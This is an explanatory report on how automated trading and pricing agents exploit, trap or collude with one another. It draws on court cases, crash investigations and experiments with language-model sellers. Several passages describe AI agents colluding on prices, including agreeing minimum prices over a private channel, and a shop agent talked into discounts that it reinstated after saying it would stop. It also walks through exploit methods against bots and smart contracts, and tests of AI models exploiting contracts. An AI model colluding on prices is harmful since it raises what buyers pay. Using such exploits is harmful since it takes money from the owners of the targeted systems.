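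Back-running appears to be expensive for the institution. When the fast firms joined in one standard deviation more heavily, the order cost the institution $4,480 more. That roughly doubles the average cost of an order, which was $4,294 in unfavourable price movement. The fast firms' gross profit was only $850 higher. Other traders may have collected some of the difference, and part of it may not be a transfer between traders, because good news about a company would have raised its share price anyway. Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that the fast firms caused the extra cost.

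Profiting from a fund's orders fits the definition of predation if the fund splits them so regularly that others can recognize them, because that regularity is a predictable mistake. But any large order leaves some trace, however well the fund disguises it. A rival that trades on the trace also moves the price sooner to where the fund's information suggests it belongs, which economists call price discovery. After the fast firms turned, the institutions' share of trading fell by about half, possibly because the institutions had noticed and slowed down.

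Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, come closer to showing cause and effect, because they studied a Canadian rule change that discouraged fast firms from sending orders. Afterwards, institutions' trades moved prices less, especially those of well-informed institutions. When fast firms were active, they competed with the institutions for the same shares. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute only a third of this competition to back-running and the rest to inventory management. For example, a fast firm that supplied a fund with 1,000 shares in the morning wants to buy 1,000 back to reverse that trade, and if the fund is still buying, the two raise the price against each other.

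### What other traders get in return

The Canadian rule change also widened the gap between the best buying and selling prices once the fast firms sent fewer orders. A small investor, whose whole order can be filled at the best price, mostly cares about that gap. A fund that trades for hours cares more about how far its own orders push the price. Fast firms can therefore make trading cheaper for small investors and more expensive for large funds.

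Van Kervel and Menkveld also cite five studies in which high-frequency trading narrowed spreads and two in which it made prices more accurate. The evidence on sudden price swings is mixed. In London, the six fastest firms supplied 42% of the liquidity even in races. In Sweden, high-frequency traders sold to institutions for the first few hours of an order, and van Kervel and Menkveld suggest that they may accept a loss at that stage to find out which orders are large. If so, the institutions with the longest orders partly pay for everyone else's cheaper trading.

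The long fall in trading costs is weaker evidence that the fastest firms help investors than it may appear. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as computers replaced people on trading floors. Automation clearly helped investors, but much of that benefit came before firms competed over microseconds, since high-frequency firms arrived mainly in the late 2000s.

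Back-running predates fast computers. When human brokers handled large orders, they saw their clients' plans directly and could tip one another off, and regulators found it hard to enforce the ban on such tips. Van Kervel and Menkveld think back-running may well be less common now.

### How far the comparison carries

A loss of half a basis point on a $20 item is a tenth of a cent, which would be trivial in most negotiations. In Anthropic's office market, where goods averaged $20, a buyer with the weaker agent paid about $2.45 more. The difference comes largely from the kind of market. On an exchange, thousands of identical shares trade at a price everyone can see, so a slow firm's offer can be wrong only by the amount the price has just moved. Two agents haggling over a second-hand bicycle have no such reference, so they can settle anywhere between the least the seller will accept and the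 most the buyer will pay. Exchange data are therefore a poor guide to how much a weak negotiator loses per deal.

They are more useful wherever an agent posts an offer that anyone can accept automatically, like the machine part still on sale at 80 after its value had risen to 120. As on an exchange, the first buyer to respond gets the full gain of 40 and the second gets nothing. The newer agent won't necessarily win, though. A recent language model that reasons for several seconds could lose to a ten-year-old script that buys anything below 100.

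In a negotiation without a standing offer, by contrast, answering a millisecond sooner helps very little. Bargaining skill, better forecasts and knowledge of the other agent's habits matter more, and the data on the London races doesn't measure any of them.

The slow firms in these studies also differ from an agent that its owner has forgotten, because professionals run them, watch their results and can change their prices or leave. Many of these firms chose not to buy the fastest connection. The leaders upgraded so often that the data contain no example of a strong firm that stopped upgrading while others improved. The data show how much a firm loses by being slower than its rivals at a given moment, but not how that loss grows over years of neglect.

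The evidence on large orders probably applies better to AI agents, because it concerns predictability. A buying agent that needs 1,000 parts and orders 50 every morning creates the same kind of pattern as a pension fund. The Swedish institutions seem to have slowed their trading after others spotted them, whereas a fixed agent would keep buying at the same pace and might lose more. But the fast firms found these orders by watching a public stream of trades for hours. A supplier in a private negotiation sees only its own dealings with the buyer, unless suppliers share information or a common platform shares it for them.

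Losses would also be harder to measure in a private negotiation, which has no market price to check against. Aquilina and colleagues could judge every race by the market price ten seconds later.

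## Cases of exploited trading bots and of crashes

Trading data show what slower firms lose on average, while court judgments and accident investigations describe how someone exploited a particular program, what it cost, and how long the owner took to notice. In the best-documented case, two people trading from home profited from the exploit.

### Two day traders and a predictable market maker

In 2007 the brokerage Timber Hill ran a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. Two day traders who didn't know each other found the same flaw in it. According to a judgment by Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), in some thinly traded shares the program moved both its buying and selling prices after every trade, however small, even when a buyer took only part of what it was offering. According to Information Age, one of the traders told a Norwegian newspaper that a handful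 of trades was enough to show how the program behaved.

Suppose the program offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 101. It raises both prices by 1 krone whenever somebody buys from it, and lowers both by 1 whenever somebody sells to it. The traders' method had three phases.

| Phase | What the trader does | Cash in or out (kroner) | Program's buying and selling prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
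| 1 | Buys 1,000 shares at 101 | −101,000 | 100 and 102 |
| 2 | Buys 10 shares five times, at 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106 | −5,200 | 105 and 107 |
| 3 | Sells 350 shares three times, at 105, 104 and 103 | +109,200 | 102 and 104 |

The trader ends up with no shares and a profit of 3,000 kroner, and the program loses the same amount. The five tiny purchases cost little, but they raise the price at which the program buys back the whole block. If the program had instead moved its prices by 1 krone for every 1,000 shares, those purchases would have raised the price by only 0.05 kroner. The trader would then have got at most 100.05 kroner each for shares that cost 101.

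The traders also used the method in reverse, selling a block of shares, pushing the price down and buying them back. They usually had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else's trade spoiled the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 cases and the other with 30, between November 2007 and March 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or about 5,800 and 5,200 per case.

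The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms from December onwards. On March 14, trading in one of the shares became so erratic that the exchange halted it, but the charges against one trader cover the period up to March 31.

This is a clear case of predation, because the traders caused the program's mistake and then profited from it. Their advantage came from having watched the program, which kept responding in the same way. They had no newer software or special speed.

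### Why the court acquitted them

A district court convicted both traders in 2010, giving them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeals court acquitted them the next year. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittals by three votes to two on May 2, 2012.

All five judges agreed that the conduct fitted the wording of the law. Norway's ban on market manipulation covered trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that hold a price at an artificial level. The small purchases did both. The law exempted legitimate practices that the financial regulator had accepted, but the regulator had never accepted this one.

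The majority relied on an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law, which lets a court decline to punish conduct that fits the words of a statute if lawmakers did not mean to make it a crime. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, gave the example of an investor who splits a large order into small ones to hide it. That also sends a misleading signal about demand, but nobody treats it as manipulation.

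Webster then had to decide whether the traders' conduct was acceptable in the same way. They had clearly meant to move the price, and they had no respectable reason beyond profit. In their favour, the court's experts and many people in the market considered the practice acceptable. The traders had risked real money in open trades and given no false information. They were also too small to do the market much harm, and because they left shares unbought at each price, other traders had little reason to think the shares were worth more. The majority also saw a benefit in their trading, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices so irrationally.

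Webster also argued that a firm may sensibly choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept that others will sometimes profit from its habits, because a better program might cost more than the losses. The same argument applies to any owner of an old agent. Webster was reluctant to use criminal law against people who adapt to such a program, but the judgment describes the conclusion as reached "under tvil" (with doubt).

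The dissenting judges drew the opposite conclusion from the program's rigidity. Judge Tønder wrote that a person who traded this badly would soon notice the losses and stop. The program couldn't correct itself, so the traders could continue for months until the people responsible for it found out. Tønder also doubted that Timber Hill was the only one affected. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products. In Tønder's view, the traders should have reported the flaw to the regulator instead of using it dozens of times.

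### Bots that trade around pending orders

On the Ethereum blockchain, orders often wait in public for a few seconds before the network carries them out. This gives automated traders time to place their own orders around them. *SoK* (2022) defines a sandwich attack as one in which a trader places one transaction right before the victim's and another right after it to profit from the victim's loss.

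Many of these trades go through a pool, a smart contract that holds two currencies and sets its price by formula. A common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 100,000 tokens, and charges no fee. A trader sends an order to spend 10 ether, which would normally buy 9,091 tokens. A bot detects the waiting order and spends 5 ether first, getting 4,762 tokens. The trader's 10 ether now buys only 8,282 tokens, 9% fewer than without the bot, and pushes the price up further. The bot then sells its tokens for 5.97 ether, a gain of 0.97.

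The victim can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens to accept, which works like a reservation price. With a minimum of 9,000, the order in the example would fail instead of going through at the worse price. But if the minimum is too low, the bot can read it and take nearly everything above it.

These bots are also predictable. They buy whatever someone else seems about to buy, so an attacker can offer them a false opportunity. *Why Trick Me* (2023) describes pools in which the creator has coded a token so that traders can buy it but can't sell it. Once enough bots and people have bought the token, the creator withdraws the valuable currency they paid.

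In June 2026 an attacker set a more elaborate trap for jaredfromsubway, one of Ethereum's most active sandwich bots since early 2023. The attacker took about $7.5 million, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026). Over several weeks, the attacker created 66 fake tokens that imitated well-known currencies, and fake pools for trading them. To trade in these pools, the bot had to give the attacker's contracts permission to spend its real money. Small trades worked normally and earned the bot small, real profits, but after larger trades the permission stayed open. The attacker let these permissions build up and then used them all in a single transaction.

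A supplier uses a similar plan when it treats a buyer well for months and then cuts quality. The bot's record also suggests that it didn't compare its risk with its possible gain. A month earlier, it had committed more than $1.14 million to trade ahead of an order from Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, that was worth a few dollars. Like the Norwegian day traders, the attacker may have needed only patience and a good understanding of the bot's rules. Nobody has identified the attacker, so there is no way to know whether newer software helped.

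### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited the way sandwich bots trade. US prosecutors said the brothers took about $25 million from three traders' bots in 12 seconds. Federal prosecutors had never brought this kind of fraud case before, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

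The brothers set up more than a dozen validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to Ethereum. When one of these validators was next in line, they sent bait orders to buy rarely traded tokens, as DL News' *Court dispatch* describes. The bots bought the tokens first, to resell them at a profit once the bait orders had raised the price. At trial, prosecutors showed one bot paying $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. A person would see at once that this price was absurd, but the bot's trade depended on reselling the tokens moments later.

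Most validators use MEV-Boost, a program in which specialist firms choose the order of transactions and a go-between, called a relay, passes the finished block to the validator. The validator is supposed to commit to the block before seeing its contents, which gave the bots some protection against validators changing the block. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that the brothers' validator signed a summary of the block with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and revealed the block's contents anyway. The brothers then replaced their bait purchases with sales, which left the bots holding tokens they could hardly sell.

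The scheme therefore needed both the bots' predictable profit-seeking and a bug in MEV-Boost. Flashbots, which created that software, released a fix within 24 hours.

A jury failed to agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors wanted to try the brothers again. But on November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and two conspiracy charges, and there will be no retrial.

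Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to whoever receives it. Clarke found that the zeros "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient," since the relay never read them. Prosecutors had also argued that the bait orders were deceptive because the brothers meant to replace them. The defence answered that someone who places an order on Ethereum makes no promise about which transactions will come before or after it. Clarke agreed that the transactions contained no misrepresentation, and described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use."

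The ruling does not make trapping bots legal in every case. Clarke wrote that the court was not deciding whether the conduct was moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't used. A court could rule differently if the market had rules against such tactics. The Norwegian traders did operate on a regulated exchange, and their acquittal depended on one judge's vote.

In both cases, criminal law left the loss with the program's owner. It's unclear who some of the owners in the American case are, since FindLaw reports that two of the three alleged victims never came forward.

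### AI models against old contracts

The attackers in these cases had to study their targets themselves. AI models can now do some of that work on smart contracts, whose code is often public and usually can't be changed after deployment.

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes connected to Anthropic, published a test of ten AI models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models attacked simulated copies of the blockchains, so nobody lost money. With up to eight attempts at each contract, the models together exploited 207 of them.

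Some of the models could have read about the original attacks during training. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of the 20. Within about a year, the share of such contracts that AI models could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, and the amount they took in simulation rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million.

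Attackers from different generations faced the same targets, so the result bears directly on what a newer agent can do to an older program. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of tools, recovery from errors and persistence on long tasks. The median amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack also fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. All of these models are now at least a year old, and the newest models available are considerably stronger.

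Two contracts made up 92% of the value in the later group, so the money figures depend on very few cases. The amount an attacker could take depended mainly on how much the contract held, and had no clear connection with the contract's age at the time of the attack. The test included only contracts that had been successfully attacked, so this doesn't show that old contracts are as safe as new ones.

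Security specialists think old contracts are in more danger than before. In early 2026, DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* reported that attackers were using AI to search neglected code, including contracts that held only a few hundred dollars. Searching used to take so long that only large targets were worth the effort. One likely example is the theft of $26 million from Truebit, a blockchain project whose contract was more than five years old and calculated prices incorrectly. Several researchers suspected that AI had helped find the flaw, but nobody confirmed it. Specialists also saw identical attacks on many contracts at once, which suggests automation but not necessarily AI, since an ordinary script could produce the same pattern.

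Some contracts in these reports trade at prices set by a formula, like the pool in the sandwich example, and an attacker can profit by getting them to trade at the wrong price. Others only hold deposits, so they are not trading agents, and attacking one is closer to theft than to hard bargaining. In both cases, an author who finds a flaw before an attacker does may be unable to fix the contract and can only ask users to move their money.

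### A shop agent that gave away stock

People can exploit some agents just by talking to them. The shopkeeping agent that journalists talked into giving away a PlayStation came from *Project Vend*, which Anthropic began in 2025 by letting an AI agent run a small shop in its office. Employees had already persuaded an earlier version, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, to hand out discount codes and give away some items. When one employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

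### A selling program that ignored the price

A trading program's rule can become expensive even when nobody targets the program. On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already down about 4% when they fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission traced much of this "flash crash" to one large selling program.

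At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company, using several methods that did consider price and time, had taken more than five hours.

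The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. Fast traders who don't want to keep the contracts buy some of them and quickly trade them among themselves. If this raises the volume to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers who want to hold the contracts.

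Something like this happened just before prices reached their low. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading in these futures for five seconds. When it resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, even though the program was still selling.

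The fast traders in Chicago may have made the fall worse merely by following their usual routine. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified each account to compare fast traders' activity that day with the three days before. They found that the most active fast traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Those traders normally held few contracts and sold quickly when they had too many, whereas Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators sell alongside a forced seller so that they can buy back at a lower price.

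Others think the government report blamed the wrong party. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, pointed out that the order was only 1.3% of the day's trading in these futures and that the company sold more than half of it as prices recovered. The data firm Nanex argued that the program mostly waited for buyers and so couldn't have driven the price down. *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) found that trading had been growing more one-sided for hours before the crash.

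In 2015 US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. They said these orders had contributed to the crash, but Sarao had switched off the program that placed them shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders.

These accounts disagree mainly about how much blame the selling program deserves. All of them are consistent with the program having done harm, because a rule that ignores price can do the most damage in a nervous market. The comparison with the company's earlier, slower sale is weaker than it looks because the market was calmer then. The program was simple, but nothing suggests that its age mattered.

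### Old code at Knight Capital

The software's age did matter in the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after it accidentally switched on code it had stopped using in 2003. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm explains how this happened.

Knight was updating the software that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The new version reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the new version to seven servers but missed the eighth. The seven updated servers correctly handled customers' orders that arrived with that setting, but the eighth started Power Peg.

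Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. So in 2012, the eighth server couldn't detect when an order was complete. It received 212 customer orders and, in about 45 minutes, made some 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares.

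Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new version from the seven servers that were working properly. They thought the new version was at fault, but once it was removed, those servers began running Power Peg too. Before trading opened that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alarms and nobody acted on them.

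Anyone selling while Knight was buying, or buying while it was selling, could be on the other side of these trades without having studied Power Peg, and many probably didn't know what was happening. Some fast traders may have noticed the pattern and used it, but the order against Knight doesn't separate their profits from anyone else's. A predator would also have had very little time to learn how Power Peg behaved, whereas Timber Hill's program could be studied for months.

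The flaw came from combining old and new code, so Knight would have avoided the loss if it had not changed its software that day. The regulator had already required brokers to control such risks, and it fined Knight $12 million for failing to do so.

### How common such losses are

Cases like these become public because someone lost a large amount, an alarm went off or prosecutors brought charges. None of this happens when an agent overpays by 2% on every purchase. We therefore can't tell from famous cases how often agents exploit one another. These cases probably leave out most small losses and so make the typical loss look larger than it is.

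Researchers can also search for small exploits on public blockchains, because every completed trade leaves a record. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) counted 2,932 sandwich attacks in November and December 2024 on Ethereum orders sent through private channels, which are meant to hide orders from bots. The victims lost $409,237, or about $131 per order, and one address was attacked 28 times. The owner of a neglected agent should expect something closer to these repeated small losses than to the $25 million loss in the Peraire-Bueno case.

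Counting every suspicious trading pattern as an attack can greatly overstate the number of attacks. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) searched for sandwich attacks on rollups, which are cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. Most of the trades that looked like sandwiches were not genuine attacks, and the typical suspected sandwich lost a little money for the supposed attacker.

In the test of AI models on smart contracts, success rates depended heavily on which contracts were included. The models exploited 51% of contracts with known flaws. When Xiao and colleagues had two models search 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws, each found two exploitable ones, or 0.07%. The comparison isn't exact, since the models had only one attempt at each newer contract. But the 51% figure would badly mislead an owner who wants to know the chance that a model can break a randomly chosen contract.

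Even a rare flaw can be worth looking for if the search is cheap. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and the two attacks it found were worth $3,694 in simulation, for a profit of only $218. A real thief used one of the flaws to take about $1,000 four days after the models had found it.

*No Place to Hide* (2026) found seven bots that carried out 30,607 sandwich attacks on Ethereum orders that had never been made public. The bots replaced one another, usually within a week, and similarities in their code indicate that they all belonged to one owner. The bots active in 2024 paid 86% and 53% of their gross profit in fees, while the two still active in 2026 paid 37% and 30%. The owner was therefore keeping a much larger share of what the victims lost, perhaps because the later bots were better built or because there was less competition by then.

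## Unequal pricing algorithms and collusion

In most of the cases above, one trader's gain came from the trader on the other side. Two shops that sell the same product don't trade with each other. The shop with the better pricing agent may take some of the other's customers, but the gap between the agents can also raise both shops' prices. Both owners then gain at their customers' expense.

### Five online shops at different speeds

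In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) recorded hourly prices for allergy medicines from April 2018 to October 2019 at the five largest US online retailers in that category, as judged by Google search data. The five were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, but the paper uses letters to hide which is which.

| Shop | When it could change prices | Average price for the same product |
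|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | Lowest |
| B | Any hour | 6.6% above A |
| C | Once a day | 9.6% above A |
| D | Once a week | 28% above A |
| E | Once a week | 33% above A |

The fast shops' software seems to respond to the slow shops' prices. In the three days after shop D changed a product's price, shop A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and shop B 34% more often.

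The slow shops' higher prices could have other causes. Brown and MacKay tested whether shipping and distribution costs explained the difference and found that they mostly didn't, but shops D and E may have customers who care less about price. The data measure speed, not software age, and a shop may update weekly because of how it is managed rather than because its software is old.

### How a slow shop can raise both prices

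Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells

1 − *p* + *r*/2

units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. A shop's profit is then highest when it charges 1/2 + *r*/4. If both shops set their prices at the same time, the only price that suits both is 0.667. This is the competitive price, meaning that neither shop can gain by changing its own price alone.

Now suppose that one shop can change its price only once a week, while the other reacts at once. The slow shop's owner knows that for every 0.04 she adds to her price, the fast shop will add 0.01. She will therefore lose fewer customers than if the fast shop kept its price fixed, so a higher price becomes worthwhile. With the fast shop's reaction included, the slow shop sells 1.25 − 0.875*p* units at price *p*, and its best price is 0.714.

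| | Both set prices together | One slow, one fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shop's price | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| Fast shop's price | 0.667 | 0.679 |
| Slow shop's profit | 0.444 | 0.446 |
| Fast shop's profit | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Units sold by both | 1.333 | 1.304 |

Both shops earn more, though the fast one gets nearly 90% of the increase. Buyers lose about 0.039 from higher prices and the purchases they give up. That is more than twice the 0.018 that the two shops gain, because the shops also lose some sales. The slow shop benefits from being unable to change its price, like the buyer's agent that never offered more than 70.

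The effect is larger when customers switch shops more readily. In Brown and MacKay's example, every customer who leaves one shop because of its price goes to the other. The competitive price is 1, but when one shop is slow and the other instant, the slow shop charges 1.5 and the instant one 1.25. The slow shop earns 12.5% more than under competition, and the instant one earns 56% more. If the slow shop bought equally fast software, both prices would fall back to 1, so its owner has a reason to stay slow even though the rival gains more.

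This works only if someone sets the slow shop's price with the fast shop's reaction in mind, and nobody does that for an agent its owner has forgotten. In the first example, if the forgotten shop's price is stuck at 0.667, the fast shop's best price is also 0.667 and nothing changes. If it is stuck at 1, the fast shop charges 0.75 and earns 0.563, while the forgotten shop earns only 0.375 and loses out along with the buyers.

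Brown and MacKay also fitted their model to the five shops. It predicts that average prices were 5% higher than if all five had set them at the same time, that profits were 10% higher, and that buyers gained 4% less from their purchases. These figures depend on the model being right about why the slow shops charge more.

Equal speed doesn't guarantee competitive prices either, if both shops commit to rules that base their prices on each other's. In Brown and MacKay's example, each shop charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both then charge 1.5, the price a cartel would choose, and neither gains by changing its rule. Badly chosen rules can push prices even higher. On Amazon, one bookseller's software set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's software charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round raised the prices by about 27%, and a book about flies was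 eventually listed at nearly $24 million.

### Software that learns to keep prices high

Economists speak of algorithmic collusion when pricing software holds prices above the competitive level, with or without any agreement between its owners. Most research on it has used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, such as after each possible pair of prices in the last round. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged. With the settings that Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the rule is

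new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

The program usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, less and less often as time passes.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two pricing algorithms can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cuts its price, the other cuts too, and after a while both raise their prices again. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) explains why a rival would cooperate with a learned algorithm of this kind. Undercutting it brings one round of extra profit, then a period of low prices, so the rival earns more by keeping its price high. Because the algorithm eventually raises its price again, one mistake doesn't end the arrangement.

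Learning to do this takes a very long time. Calvano and colleagues counted the learning as finished when the program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than 11 years for that stretch alone. The owner could train the program in a simulation first, but real rivals might behave differently from simulated ones. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites earlier work showing that competitors can also easily exploit these older algorithms.

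Researchers also disagree about whether the programs learn to collude. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude, and there is no evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds high prices even among algorithms that ignore their rivals' prices and so cannot punish a rival for cutting them. By contrast, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a minimum probability that Q-learning sellers end up with lasting high prices. It also shows that a program's starting scores alone can decide the outcome.

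Customers pay the same high price whether the old program punishes price cuts or has merely stopped experimenting, but the difference matters for a newer rival. If the old program punishes price cuts, the newer one may do best by keeping its own price high. If the old program has stopped experimenting, the newer one can undercut it without retaliation, taking its customers and charging them less. Some programs may fall between the two. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) found that one Q-learner can profit from another's cooperative phases by experimenting more, but that those phases disappear if it experiments too much.

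### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing tools based on machine learning spread after 2017. Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software. Margins didn't rise when only one station had adopted it, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

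This seems to conflict with the two-shop example, in which a single fast shop raises both prices. The effect of one adopter may have been too small to detect, since the slow shop in the example earns only 0.4% more. Or the other station's staff may already have been checking their rival's price often enough that software made little difference. Brown and MacKay suggest that the German stations either colluded or both committed to rules that followed each other's prices. The German study compares stations with and without pricing software, so it can't show what happens when one station's software is newer than the other's.

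### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can price a product without years of practice. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was 1.47, and a cartel would have charged 1.92. The agents saw each other's past prices and could write notes to themselves, but they couldn't communicate with each other. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention colluding.

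Prices settled above the competitive level, but how far above depended on a few words in the agents' instructions. Agents who were also told that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales set an average price of about 1.69. When the instructions instead repeated that profit came first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the cartel price.

Fish and colleagues also tested one possible cause. They rewound the experiment to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. It chose a substantially higher price than it had with its original notes. This is stronger evidence than the agents' own explanations, because only the notes had changed.

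The problem persists with more capable models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which came out two years after the original tests, the average price was 1.79.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game with three to eight sellers. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The second result matters more legally because competition law generally requires an agreement.

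Anthropic attributes this partly to the agents' similarity. But similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

### When the sellers' agents differ

Keppo and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a gap between pricing algorithms could break collusion. In their first two-shop example, both shops in a cartel would charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. If one shop drops its price to 0.667, it earns 0.556 in that round, a gain of 0.056. If the other shop notices, both charge 0.667 from then on, and each earns 0.056 less per round than in the cartel.

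Say the other shop notices an undercut with probability *ρ*. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as the cheater values next round's profit at no less than

1/(1 + *ρ*)

of this round's. If the other shop always notices, the threshold is 50%. If it notices one undercut in five, the threshold rises to 83%. A newer agent therefore has more reason to cheat an old one that is bad at detecting price cuts. Buyers benefit if this ends the collusion.

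Keppo and colleagues then tested pairs of agents that mostly ran on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The competitive price was 1.47, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Each result comes from ten runs.

| Pair | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents with the same data | 1.80 | 22% |
| The 32-billion model and a 14-billion one | 1.78 | 21% |
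| One patient agent, one told to count only immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

The last two rows probably overstate how much pairing different algorithms lowers prices. Prices in those pairs never settled, so Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two final-round prices instead of an average. Still, these pairs come closest to testing a recent agent against older pricing software, and collusion mostly failed. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner's price kept jumping, and the language model eventually lowered its own.

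A difference in model size hardly changed the price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model settled on a price near 1.75 and the smaller one near 1.80. By the paper's demand formula, the larger model's owner earned about 54% more than under competition, and the smaller model's owner 34% more. The larger model took some of the smaller one's sales, and customers paid about a fifth more than they would have under competition.

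The pair with unequal data reached a similar outcome at lower prices. The agent that could see its rival's past prices found that they stayed at 1.60 and set its own at 1.55. By the same formula, its profit is about 24% above the competitive level and its rival's is about 11% above.

A lower price in a mixed pair doesn't always make collusion less harmful or less profitable. When Keppo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the cartel price of 1.92. At that price, so many customers leave that each seller earns only about 7% more than under competition. A patient agent paired with an impatient one charged 2.00 on average, which saved customers money but also helped the sellers, who earn nearly the full cartel profit if both charge that price.

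Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers also breaks up collusion, since four agents charged only 11% more than the competitive price and five only 3% more. But they measured every group against the competitive price for two sellers. Lee puts the competitive price for four sellers in this market at 1.33. The four agents charged 1.63, about 23% more, which is almost the same markup as with two agents.

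### Who gains from a mixed market

Lee's own experiment is the most detailed evidence on mixed markets. It used small, cheap models from four companies, with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, and Lee ran each mix of models 20 times. A cartel would have charged 2.05. In the table, 0% means the sellers earned what they would under competition, and 100% means they earned as much as a cartel would.

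| Sellers | Average price | Share of a cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

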